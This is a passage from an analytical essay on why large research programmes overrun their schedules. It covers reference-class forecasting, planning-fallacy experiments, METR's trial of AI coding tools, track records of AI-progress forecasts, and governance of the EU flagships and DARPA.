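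*Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* applies the method to nuclear projects. A fifth of the projects in its data took more than twice as long as planned, so a planner who wanted an 80% chance of finishing on time would have to double the schedule. According to Flyvbjerg, the method was first used in practice in British transport planning. In 2004 the UK's transport department and Treasury decided to use it when appraising large projects, initially for their costs.

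### How much the choice of class matters

The next table shows how long a four-year plan would take if it overran by each group's average. The figure for the ten software surveys, which date from 1984 to 2002, comes from Budzier and Flyvbjerg's review of earlier work.

| Reference class | Mean overrun | Duration of a four-year plan |
|---|---|---|
| Software projects in ten surveys | 22% | 4.9 years |
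| SpaceX projects | 40% | 5.6 years |
| Ten US weapons systems | 50% | 6.0 years |
| 1,471 IT projects | 55% | 6.2 years |
| NASA missions | 57% | 6.3 years |
| Little's 106 software projects | 100% | 8.0 years |

Four of the six classes give answers between 5.6 and 6.3 years, but Flyvbjerg contributed to three of those four datasets, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if the datasets were independent. Flyvbjerg claims that the method bypasses both optimism and deliberate overpromising, but someone still has to pick the class, and that person may have an interest in the answer. A promoter who wanted an early date, for example, could choose the ten surveys and defend the choice credibly.

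Flyvbjerg concedes that choosing a reference class of past projects is harder for new technologies, which have few precedents, and that a forecast based on past projects may miss an outcome more extreme than any of theirs. He answers that most projects use well-known technology and are new only to the people running them. This is true of railways and payroll systems, but much less true of brain simulations.

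Even with a suitable class of projects, expressing delay as a percentage of planned duration may mislead, because it assumes that a plan twice as long will slip by twice as many months. Vazquez (2023) writes in *Emerge of scaling in project schedules* that he knows of no argument to justify this assumption. He works for a project-scheduling company and derived an alternative from a mathematical model and the schedules of 118 construction projects. By his formula, doubling the number of activities in a project adds only about 15% to the typical delay, while doubling the length of the longest activity adds about 60%. If he is right, a percentage from three-year projects would overstate the delay of a ten-year programme whose tasks are no longer than theirs.

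Vazquez's model gives most of the construction projects a 95% chance of a delay longer than roughly ten years. That seems far too pessimistic, perhaps because the model leaves out what managers do to recover lost time. His objection to the usual percentage still stands, but his replacement needs more testing against completed projects.

### Cancelled and rebaselined projects

Flyvbjerg and colleagues left cancelled IT projects out of their data because organisations rarely record how those ended. They expect that including them would make the results worse. Meadows and Marquis's figures support this, since projects that failed technically or commercially went further over budget than successful ones. Willingness to share data probably affected the results too, because only 29 of the 367 firms that Flyvbjerg and colleagues approached took part, and firms with embarrassing records had more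 reason to refuse.

Cancellations can change a forecast a great deal. If the team in the earlier example learns of three more comparable projects, all cancelled, its class grows to 13. The middle project now has an overrun of 50%, so the even-odds forecast rises from 5.4 to six years. The team can no longer make a forecast with 80% confidence, because only 10 of the 13 projects, or 77%, finished. This cancellation rate is plausible, since Budzier and Flyvbjerg cite software studies by Jones with rates between 13% and 29%.

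Rebaselining also distorts the data, by hiding delay. If a database stores the revised schedules, a planner who applies its average overrun to a new project's first schedule will add far too little time. Marshall and Meckling found that estimates improve as development goes on, so the past projects and the new one need baselines from the same stage.

A British project to pay welfare benefits by card shows both problems. The Benefits Agency and the Post Office's counters business awarded the contract in May 1996 and expected the system by January 1999. According to Budzier and Flyvbjerg, the project had a new baseline by the end of 1996, with 12 months for software development instead of seven. When the sponsors abandoned it in May 1999, the latest forecast was for a three-year delay, which would have been an overrun of more than 110% against the original plan. A dataset of finished projects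 would omit it because the system never went live.

### Whether delay proves bias

Flyvbjerg attributes most forecasting errors to optimism and deliberate overpromising. Managers more often blame complexity, new technology, changes of scope or unexpected ground conditions. In *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo (2009) accept that these cause overruns but argue that they don't explain why the forecasts are too optimistic. Difficult ground is a familiar risk in tunnelling, for instance, so planners could allow for it, and the risk itself doesn't explain why on average they allow too little.

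Flyvbjerg's 2006 article rejects purely technical explanations of forecasting errors. If poor data and methods were to blame, the errors should average about zero and shrink as planners learn. But in transport projects, actual costs were well above the forecasts on average, and the forecasts had not improved in 70 years.

I think the first of these arguments is weaker than it looks. When outcomes have a heavy tail, an honest planner who states the most likely result will still underestimate on average. In the example of ten $1 million projects, nine estimates were exactly right and the average overrun was still 80%. The large IT dataset looks similar, since its cost estimates were typically "most likely" figures and overruns were about as common as underruns. But a heavy tail can't easily explain why nine in ten NASA missions ran late, so the case for bias is stronger there.

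The way funders choose projects can also cause overruns, even when estimates are unbiased. Suppose three teams would each need six years for the same job, and they honestly estimate five, six and seven. The average estimate is correct, but a funder who picks the shortest gets a 20% overrun. A contest that rewards the most ambitious promise has the same effect.

The economist Albert Hirschman raised a different objection in 1967, that underestimating difficulties can be a good thing. He argued that planners would never start if they knew how much trouble lay ahead, and that once in trouble they find creative ways out. Ansar and Flyvbjerg reply that NASA's record shows projects running into the trouble he described, but doesn't support his claim that planners find creative ways out of it. Their statistics mainly measure time and money, so they can't settle whether the late missions were worth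 having.

A forecaster can use a reference class without knowing why its projects were late, provided the new project resembles them. If the new project differs, the forecaster needs to know what caused the delays. For example, a team that got its funding without competing for it needs a smaller correction to its schedule if competition for funding caused most of the delay in the class. But if the delay came from tasks that had to wait for one another, that team should expect to be as late as the rest.

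## Experiments and surveys on predicting how long work will take

Records of finished projects show how late they were but seldom explain the delay. Psychologists can rule out some causes by studying simpler cases, such as a student predicting when she will finish her thesis. She isn't competing for a grant, so she has little reason to promise an early date, and she has no partners to wait for. If she still finishes later than she predicted, sincere optimism becomes a more likely explanation.

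In most of these experiments, people took longer to finish their own work than they expected. Forecasters of AI progress have often made the opposite mistake and expected results later than they came.

### Students' predictions of their own work

For *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo, all close to finishing their honours theses, to predict their submission date as accurately as possible. On average the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5, an overrun of 64%. These averages exclude four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later, so the true average delay was longer.

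Only 30% of the students submitted by the date they had predicted. Buehler and colleagues had also asked them when they would submit if everything went as badly as it possibly could, and just under half met that date.

It is probably a coincidence that the 64% overrun is close to the averages for NASA missions and IT projects. In the same researchers' other experiments, students' own tasks also overran on average, but by anywhere from 18% to 84%.

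Students who predicted later dates still tended to finish later, with a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. The predictions were therefore a fairly good guide to which of two theses would be finished first, even though the dates themselves were wrong.

Buehler and colleagues also tested whether students made optimistic predictions only to look efficient. They asked another 104 students to predict when they would finish one piece of schoolwork and one other task, such as fixing a bicycle. They told some of the students that the purpose was to compare predictions with results, which gave those students a reason to be careful, but their predictions were just as optimistic as the others'. On average, the students were 74% sure of finishing their schoolwork by the predicted time, but only 37% did.

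Deadlines had more effect than predictions on when students finished. Students with an outside deadline had 12.9 days on average, expected to need 5.9 and took 11.0. About 81% met the deadline, but only 39% met their own prediction. Research programmes often meet a fixed date by delivering weaker work, and the researchers did not measure whether any students did the same.

### What the students left out

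In a further experiment, 78 students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish an assignment. About 71% of their thoughts were plans for doing the work, and 3% were about possible problems. Only 7% were about past experience, nearly all of it past successes. The reasons students gave for once finishing late themselves were more temporary and specific than those they gave for a friend's lateness. People who blame a past delay on a temporary, specific problem, such as a broken printer, have no reason to expect another delay.

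Buehler and colleagues tested whether neglect of the past caused the optimism by giving 123 students a computer assignment that took about an hour and was due in one or two weeks. A computer recorded when they finished. One group only predicted when they would finish. A second group first recalled how close to the deadline they had finished similar assignments. The third group also recalled this, then worked out the date they would finish if they kept to their habit, and described how that could plausibly happen.

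The researchers then asked 123 other people to predict when students in the unprompted group would finish. These observers saw the student's own prediction, along with the student's plans, past record or both.

| Who made the prediction | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished by the predicted time | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students with no prompt | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29% | 1.8 days |
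| Students who recalled past assignments | 5.3 | 6.3 | 38% | 2.0 days |
| Students who recalled them and applied them | 7.0 | 7.0 | 60% | 1.9 days |
| Observers | 8.5 | 6.8 | 68% | 2.7 days |

Recalling the past made no significant difference by itself. Students could report that they usually finished about a day before the deadline and then predict a much earlier finish. Requiring them to connect the past to the present task doubled the share who finished by the time they had predicted, but individual predictions were no more accurate. The predictions were now too late about as often as they were too early, so the errors cancelled out on average. Meadows and Marquis got a similar result when they corrected industrial laboratories' cost estimates.

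The students' memories were also a poor guide. They finished this assignment earlier than they said they usually did, so predictions based directly on their remembered habits would have been far too pessimistic. A forecaster who wants to use past projects therefore needs written records of them.

On average, the observers predicted that students would finish 1.7 days later than they did. Nearly half of the observers mentioned the student's past record, compared with 2% of the students, and observers were about four times as likely as students to mention possible problems. But even observers who saw only the student's plans expected the work to take 8.0 days. The observers were pessimistic where the students had been optimistic, and their predictions were no more accurate.

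### The curriculum team

Flyvbjerg retells a story that Daniel Kahneman often used to illustrate the planning fallacy. Kahneman belonged to a team developing a curriculum for a new subject in Israeli high schools. Each member wrote down how long the rest of the work would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months.

Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had taken from the same stage. He replied, with some discomfort, that about 40% had given up and the rest had needed seven to ten years. He also thought this team was slightly below average. The team carried on and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the result.

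This is one case, remembered by a participant and repeated because it is such a clear example, so it shouldn't count as evidence of how common such errors are. It does illustrate what the experiment with the computer assignment showed more systematically. The expert knew the history of similar teams but still made an optimistic estimate, because he had not connected that history to his estimate until someone asked.

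### Which remedies work

Researchers distinguish the hours a person spends on a task from the date the person finishes it. In *Backward planning*, Wiese, Buehler and Griffin (2016) report that people are more prone to underestimate the finishing date than the hours, because the date also depends on interruptions, competing work and procrastination. A research team could therefore estimate the labour for an experiment correctly and still miss its milestone.

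Breaking a task into parts is a popular remedy with mixed results. Kruger and Evans (2004) found that people gave longer estimates for their Christmas shopping after listing everyone they had to buy for. But Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas, in *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration*, showed that the effect depends on which parts people think about. They asked 152 students how long it would take to format a document. Mentioning quick steps, such as adding italics, significantly lowered the estimates. Mentioning slow steps raised them, though not by enough to rule out chance.

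In another of their experiments, 101 students estimated how long they would need to get ready for a date. Those reminded of an early step, taking off their jogging clothes, gave longer estimates than those reminded of a late one, putting on the clothes they had chosen. Hadjichristidis and colleagues think people imagine the steps ahead of them in more detail than those behind. Nobody actually formatted the document or got ready for the date, so these experiments don't show which estimates were more realistic.

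Prompting people to think about obstacles has made their time predictions more realistic in some experiments but not in others. Wiese and colleagues suggest that people who want to finish soon find reasons to dismiss the obstacles. They add that making a detailed plan can increase optimism. A work plan with hundreds of tasks is therefore weak evidence that a programme's dates are realistic.

Wiese and colleagues tested backward planning, in which people start from the finished task and work back to the present. In all four of their experiments, backward planners predicted later finishing dates than people who planned forwards. Only one experiment compared the predictions with real finishing times, and in that one the backward planners' predictions were less biased.

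The best-measured effects in these studies come from the 1994 experiments. Making students apply their past experience raised the share who finished on time from 29% to 60%, and asking for the worst case raised it from 30% to 49%. Neither method reduced the typical size of the prediction error. Both would still be useful to a funder that mainly wants to avoid late results, as long as finishing early causes few problems.

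These studies all concern short tasks, mostly done by students working alone. The 1994 article cites one older study of professional engineers, who consistently underestimated how long overhauling power station equipment would take. The experiments show that optimism can arise without any pressure to overpromise, but not how much of a ten-year programme's delay it causes.

### Programmers and AI tools

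People can also misjudge how much a new tool will speed up their work. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested this with a randomised trial in 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 experienced programmers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random whether they could use AI on each task, and measured:

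change in time = (average time with AI ÷ average time without AI) − 1

The programmers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%, but it increased it by 19% (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Afterwards they still believed that AI had saved them 20%. Outside experts were further off, with 34 economists predicting a time saving of 39% and 54 machine-learning specialists predicting 38%.

The programmers knew roughly which tasks would take longest, as their predicted times had correlations of about 0.6 with the actual times. But they misjudged how the AI tool would affect their speed. Becker and colleagues found that the programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent time checking and cleaning up the rest. They also knew their own code so well that the AI had less to add.

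That result applies to the tools of early 2025 and is now out of date. METR started a follow-up with 57 programmers in August 2025, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) warned in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that its results were unreliable because many people no longer wanted to work without AI. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for programmers who had also been in the original trial, and 4% less for new recruits, but both confidence intervals included zero. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, so METR (2026) thinks the true time saving was probably larger.

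Self-reports are much more positive. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, and median estimates of the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains. Programmers in 2026 may well be much faster than before, but the 2025 trial is a good reason not to rely on their own estimates of the gain.

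### Early predictions of human-level AI

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had helped write some of the first AI programs, made the same kind of error as the thesis students, on a larger scale. In 1958 they predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. That took 39 years, an overrun of 290%.

Simon went further in 1965 and predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. More than 40 years after those 20 years ended, AI systems can do much of that work but not all of it. Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote in 1967 that people would largely solve the problem of artificial intelligence within a generation.

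People remember these predictions partly because they failed so badly, so they may not be typical of what researchers expected at the time. They also came from people describing the future of their own work.

### Surveys and tournaments

More recent forecasts are easier to judge because researchers collected them systematically and waited for the results. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI experts, included many milestones that the experts expected within a decade, partly so that others could later check the forecasts' reliability. The reason it gave for hope was that progress in fields such as computer hardware and genomics had been surprisingly regular, even though nobody could predict individual breakthroughs.

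An early tournament went fairly well. Between December 2018 and December 2019, the forecasting site Metaculus and the AI Index collected 2,700 predictions on AI. They scored them with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is:

Brier score = (probability given to "yes" − outcome)²

*Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) reports an average Brier score of 0.146 for forecasts on yes-or-no questions. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. A forecaster who always gave the correct answer a 62% chance would score about 0.146. Many of the questions were still open, and those that settle first may be easier to forecast.

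From 2021 to 2023, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran a forecasting experiment on AI benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), both AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments) underestimated progress on tests such as MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The superforecasters were further off than the experts.

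The Forecasting Research Institute found the same pattern in a larger tournament in 2022, with 169 experts and superforecasters. Its article *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
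| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Events that a good forecaster gives a 2.3% chance do sometimes happen, but the superforecasters erred in the same direction on all four results. These errors are not independent, because language models in general improved faster than expected, and anyone who did not foresee that would probably have been wrong about all four.

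Forecasters in the same tournament also made the usual error of being too optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million. So the forecasters were not pessimistic about technology in general.

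Forecasts for a single year have been better. Epoch AI, a research group, compared the predictions that 421 people made for 2025 with what happened:

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research problems (RE-Bench, human baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity competition tasks (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
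| Everyday computer tasks (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who called technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exact, one was too high and two were too low. The forecasters were an unusual group, since half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Those who expected this to happen later did about equally well on the one-year questions, so accuracy about the next year's test scores is little help in deciding whose long-range forecast to trust.

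### The November 2026 update

Even forecasters who expected very fast progress have recently underestimated it. The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI begins to automate AI research. By August 2026, the most bullish member of the team, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave a 50% chance that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would exist before 2029. The team defines this as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team working without AI.

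On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved the date forward in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all now think this point will probably come in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top human experts at virtually every task before 2028.

Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI itself had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

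The size of the surprise is uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure from 1.3 to 3. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's assessors found most informative. Better evidence may also be hard to get, because the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

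The new dates are still forecasts. Lifland and colleagues applied several methods to the new evidence and got dates ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028. The update shows only that their forecast of the speed-up was too low. If the dates slip, AI researchers will again have expected human-level ability too early.

### Why the errors run in opposite directions

One possible explanation is that insiders predict dates that are too early and outsiders predict dates that are too late. The thesis students and Simon were forecasting their own work, while the superforecasters were forecasting other people's. The observers in the 1994 experiments were also too pessimistic, and AI experts were more accurate than superforecasters in the 2022 tournament.

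The climate results count against this. The superforecasters were outsiders to that field as well, yet they were too optimistic, and the experts were even more so. In METR's trial, outside experts overestimated the benefit of AI tools by more than the programmers did. Being close to a field seems to make people expect faster progress in it, but whether that makes them more accurate depends on how fast the field then moves.

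A thesis also depends on one author, whereas a benchmark question is settled by the first laboratory to reach the required score. Suppose six laboratories each have an independent 20% chance of reaching it this year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74%. A forecaster who pictures the progress of a typical laboratory will be far too pessimistic. The tournaments did not test whether people reason this way, but doing so can by itself produce a large gap between forecast and outcome.

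Rising investment could also explain why AI results came early. If a goal requires 100 units of work and researchers complete 10 a year, they will need ten years. If their output starts at 10 units a year and grows by 50% each year, they will finish in about 4.4 years. The Human Genome Project benefited from this kind of growth, but a programme on a fixed grant usually can't count on it. In 2025 the combined revenue of the three AI companies grew about 4.8 times, while many forecasters had assumed it would grow two or three times.

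Yet the same forecasters did well on most of the benchmarks, so unexpected money can't have mattered much within that year. Revenue is also only a rough guide to research spending, and spending takes time to affect results. Forecasters may not need to predict investment, because the trend in test scores already reflects past increases in it. In the 2022 tournament, simply extrapolating existing trends did better than individual forecasters, though partly because many questions were about things that change slowly. Several people who underestimated Cybench had not extrapolated its trend. Neglect of the trend explains more of people's surprise at the fast progress than investment does, although investment helps explain the progress itself.

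The remaining explanation is that performance is easier to achieve than understanding. A company can raise a model's score by training it with more data and computing power, without knowing how the model arrives at its answers. It can also measure each attempt immediately and keep whatever works, whereas a team trying to explain a brain has no such score to guide it.

This can't be the full explanation either, because making a computer chess champion was a performance goal and took nearly four times as long as Simon and Newell expected. DARPA's self-driving vehicle, also a performance goal, is another counterexample. As with the genome and the simulated brain, much depends on whether researchers already have a working method. By 2022, AI developers had one that kept improving with more resources.

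Forecasting research has largely not tested the other half of the explanation, that understanding comes late. The scored questions here were about test results, prices, revenue and similar quantities, and none was about when scientists would understand something. The best direct comparison is still IARPA's MICrONS programme, which roughly met its date for the map but not for the understanding. So early success on benchmarks is a weak reason to expect explanations of AI models to come early too.

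## Evaluations of governance and of public promises

A team that judges its own work realistically can still finish late because of how its funder selects, pays for and checks the work. Managers and officials control these practices, so they are worth separating from optimism and the difficulty of the science. The EU examined several of them in 2016, when its first two flagships, the Human Brain Project (HBP) and the Graphene Flagship, were three years old. The Graphene Flagship aimed to bring graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, from the laboratory into industry.

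### The interim evaluation of the flagship scheme

The European Commission asked a panel of outside experts to evaluate the FET Flagships scheme rather than its science. The panel used questionnaires and interviews to gather the views of 48 people, including participants in both flagships, scientists in the same fields who were not taking part, representatives of national ministries, and Commission officials (Carrozza, Brogren et al., 2017, *FET Flagships Interim Evaluation*). It also used technical reviews of each flagship by separate groups of scientific experts.

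This is a reasonable way to find out what frustrated people, but it can't show how many months of delay each problem caused. The Commission also paid for the evaluation of its own scheme, and the panel strongly endorsed continuing the scheme, so the panel's criticisms are probably more reliable than its praise.

The panel said that the HBP's early crisis "certainly slowed down the project", its clearest statement about delay. It concluded that a flagship's objectives should be achievable and have the support of the relevant researchers and national governments.

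After the first 30 months, the Commission funded both flagships through two-year grants. Graphene's representatives complained of a "constant bidding process" in which they had to reconcile the interests of more than 100 partners each time. The Commission planned to invite proposals during 2017 for the grant starting in April 2018, so the scientists would have to plan the next grant before finishing the work under the current one. Carrozza and colleagues recommended longer grants, with checks along the way that the work was still relevant.

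The flagships also worked under rules designed for much smaller projects. Funding was spread evenly across the years, which made it hard for managers to buy expensive equipment or build a demonstrator when an opportunity arose. But Pipa and colleagues later praised the flagship scheme as agile because the HBP had been able to redefine its objectives quickly. Both judgements may be right. If managers can change the goals more easily than the budget, the obvious response to falling behind is to reduce the goals.

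The panel called some of the key performance indicators (KPIs) "very traditional" because they counted outputs such as papers, PhD students and contacts with companies. Both flagships reported meeting or beating their KPI targets at the end of the first phase, in March 2016. By then the HBP had been through an open revolt, a mediation and a change of governance, so its KPIs were a poor warning of delay. Carrozza and colleagues suggested measuring how well a flagship phased out unpromising research, which would at least show whether managers were making difficult choices.

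Outside advisers had mostly discussed general strategy and had little to do with the detailed work plans. The panel wanted them to challenge assumptions at both levels. The European Commission's *FET Flagships* (2016), written with the directors of both projects, recommends separating scientific leadership, financial decisions and daily management from the start, which the HBP did only after its crisis.

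It is less clear who should review the programmes. Frégnac complained that the Commission kept replacing the HBP's reviewers, so few of them could compare the current goals with the original ones. The five experts who wrote the ten-year assessment had all taken part in earlier reviews of the project, so they knew its history but were also judging a course they had helped to oversee. A mix of old and new reviewers would be a sensible compromise.

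The flagships also depended on money that nobody had firmly promised. The Commission planned to provide about half of each flagship's €1 billion and expected governments, universities and companies to provide the rest. In the first joint call by national funding agencies, 13 projects linked to graphene received €9.9 million and six linked to the HBP received €3.6 million. Carrozza and colleagues concluded that the selection process had paid too little attention to national priorities. A plan that depends on hundreds of millions of euros in uncommitted funding is likely to fall short even with excellent management.

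### The Human Brain Project and the Graphene Flagship

The two flagships started in the same month and had the same planned term. The EU gave them almost the same amount, about €406 million for the HBP and €401 million for Graphene. According to Horizons' *Research Flagships*, the Graphene Flagship was on course to spend its full €1 billion by about 2027, while the HBP would get just over €600 million. Much of that difference must therefore come from sources other than the EU.

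Graphene's director, Jari Kinaret, gave an unusually specific account of its results to Chalmers, the Swedish university that coordinated it. His team reread the documents from the start of the project and found more than 100 specific promises. He said they had kept all the scientific and technological ones and delivered 60–70% of the promised applications. Unlike the HBP's KPIs, this account compared results with the original goals. However, Kinaret was assessing his own project, and an outside reviewer might have been stricter about what counted as keeping a promise.

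Graphene also fell short of early hopes for transparent conducting films and a revolution in semiconductors. The Graphene Flagship's *Ten years of research, innovation and collaboration* concedes that "the commercial reality is very different": graphene struggles to compete with existing materials in the films, and it lacks an electronic property that semiconductors need. Companies turned first to sensors and to devices that use light. This was also a change of goal, but it attracted much less attention than the HBP's.

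Some of Graphene's apparent success reflects easy targets. Horizons reports that Graphene produced over ten times as many patent applications as the Commission had aimed for. A target that a programme can beat tenfold is a poor measure of whether the programme is on schedule.

It would be convenient to treat the two flagships as an experiment in which the funder stayed the same and only the management differed. But they differed in several other ways:

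- **Type of work.** TAIPI's *Measuring the Impact of the EU Flagships Human Brain Project and Graphene*, an EU-funded study, describes the HBP as closer to basic research and Graphene as closer to applied research, and calls direct comparisons "not useful".
- **Partners.** About a quarter of Graphene's 138 early members were companies. Pipa and colleagues count eight small and medium-sized companies among the HBP's 155 partners.
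- **Number of goals.** If graphene failed in one product, researchers could try another. The public knew the HBP mainly for one goal, the simulated brain.
- **Existing knowledge.** Physicists had isolated graphene in 2004 and could measure its properties, whereas neuroscientists did not know how much detail a useful brain simulation needed.

Nautilus' *The Big Problem With "Big Science" Ventures* emphasizes that last difference. It argues that successful large projects, such as particle accelerators and the Human Genome Project, were engineering projects in fields with a settled theory. Neuroscience had no such theory. Christof Koch of the Allen Institute for Brain Science pointed out that nobody had a complete model of even a worm with 302 neurons. If this is right, the HBP would have missed its original goal even under Graphene's management.

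The comparison shows that two-year grants, EU paperwork and a consortium of 150 partners are not enough to make a flagship fail, because Graphene had all three and did not fail. They may still have delayed both projects.

### What DARPA's managers can do

The partners in an EU flagship negotiate its work plan, whereas a single programme manager at DARPA has much more control. *ARPA and SCI* quotes the economist Pierre Azoulay and his co-authors, whose definition of the DARPA model emphasises flexible administration and managers with "substantial authority" to design programmes, choose projects and actively manage them. In the Strategic Computing programme of the 1980s, managers awarded grants largely on their own judgement. They met the researchers once or twice a year, often in groups so that the teams could test one another's work.

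Giving managers control over funding could plausibly reduce delay. A manager can stop a failing project without persuading 100 partners, and can move the money to whichever component is holding up the rest. But the same freedom allows a manager to keep funding friends who repeatedly say their technology is nearly ready, a risk that *ARPA and SCI* also describes. Strategic Computing had such managers and still missed its central goal.

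Researchers have had little data to settle the question. Azoulay and colleagues wrote in 2018 that they knew of no academics other than Roland and Shiman, the historians of Strategic Computing, who had ever received internal access to DARPA's archives. Even their access was incomplete, and DARPA eventually cancelled their book contract. The only quantitative study using internal data from an agency of this kind was Goldstein and Kearney's work on ARPA-E, which funds energy research. A study of one agency can describe how its managers behave, but it can't show whether similar projects would have been later under a different system.

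Even with better data, average overruns would be hard to interpret, because stopping late projects improves the average even if no project finishes sooner. Suppose DARPA starts ten four-year projects, of which six would finish on time and four would take eight years. Cancelling those four would reduce the average overrun among completed projects from 1.6 years to zero.

| | No projects stopped | Three of the late projects stopped after two years |
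|---|---|---|
| Projects finished | 10 | 7 |
| Average overrun of finished projects | 40% | 14% |
| Total years of project funding | 56 | 38 |

By cancelling projects, the manager has saved 18 project-years of funding, which could pay for other work. That may be an excellent decision, but the average overrun falls from 40% to 14% only because it leaves out the cancelled projects. A fair comparison between DARPA and the EU would have to include cancelled projects and count how many of the original goals each funder reached.

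### How a promise becomes a requirement

Sociologists have studied how public promises affect research, and they treat a promise as more than a forecast. In his 1993 thesis, *Promising Technology*, Harro van Lente described a cycle that runs roughly as follows:

1. Researchers announce that a technology could do something valuable.
2. Sponsors give them money and time because of the promise.
3. The sponsors and researchers turn the promise into specifications, work plans and dates, so what was an option becomes a requirement.
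4. The researchers use early results to support further promises, and find it increasingly costly to withdraw the original one.

By the third step, other people are relying on a date that was originally meant to attract interest. If that date was never realistic, the project is behind schedule from the start.

In *A sociology of expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) studied how people remember earlier promises, using the example of transplanting animal organs into humans. They drew on the older idea of a "certainty trough", in which the scientists who produce a result know its weaknesses, while people slightly further away, such as investors and managers, tend to be more confident in it. This would fit Frégnac's impression that most HBP participants privately doubted the date, but it would not fit Markram, who was as close to the work as anyone and seems to have believed the date.

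Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006) reviewed this research in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*. They describe how expectations attract investment and coordinate people who would otherwise work separately, and how disappointment can then damage a whole field's reputation. The coordination can also help a promise come true. The usual example is Moore's law, the forecast that the number of components on a computer chip would double about every two years. Chip makers and their suppliers planned around this forecast, and each invested partly because it expected the others to keep up.

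Carrozza and colleagues report that graphene disappeared as a topic from other parts of the EU's research programme when the Graphene Flagship began. Many neuroscientists feared that the HBP would similarly absorb the public money for their field. The size of the HBP's promise had helped it win the grant, but it also gave outsiders a reason to oppose the project, and their opposition delayed it.

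Most of this research consists of case studies based on interviews and documents, and sociologists have tended to study heavily hyped technologies. The research explains well how a doubtful date can become binding, but it does not estimate how much delay a typical promise causes, and it includes little about modest promises that researchers quietly kept.

### Why a contest tends to pick an optimistic plan

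Choosing the shortest of several honest estimates leads to an overrun, as in the earlier example of three teams, and the expected overrun grows with the number of applicants. Suppose a job would take any team ten years. Each team makes an unbiased estimate, but the estimates vary, with a standard deviation of two years, so about two-thirds of them fall between eight and 12. The funder gives the job to the team with the shortest estimate. If the estimates are independent and follow a normal distribution, the results are:

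| Number of teams | Average winning estimate | Overrun against that estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 years | 0% |
| 2 | 8.9 years | 13% |
| 6 | 7.5 years | 34% |
| 21 | 6.2 years | 61% |

The winner's error tends to be larger when there are more teams to choose from. Smith and Winkler (2006) call this selection effect the "optimizer's curse" and recommend correcting for it by moving the winning estimate towards a more typical value.

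The effect is smaller if some teams really are faster than others, because a short estimate then partly reflects ability. If real differences account for half of the variance in the estimates, the overrun with six teams falls from 34% to about 17%. The effect also shrinks if the estimates are more accurate, or if the funder gives more weight to other qualities.

The last two rows of the table match the numbers of competitors in the flagship contest. The Commission received 21 eligible proposals in 2010, chose six for a pilot year and then picked two winners. It had fixed the term at about ten years, so the teams competed on how much they promised to achieve in that time. The same logic applies, because the team that most overestimates what it can do will make the most impressive offer.

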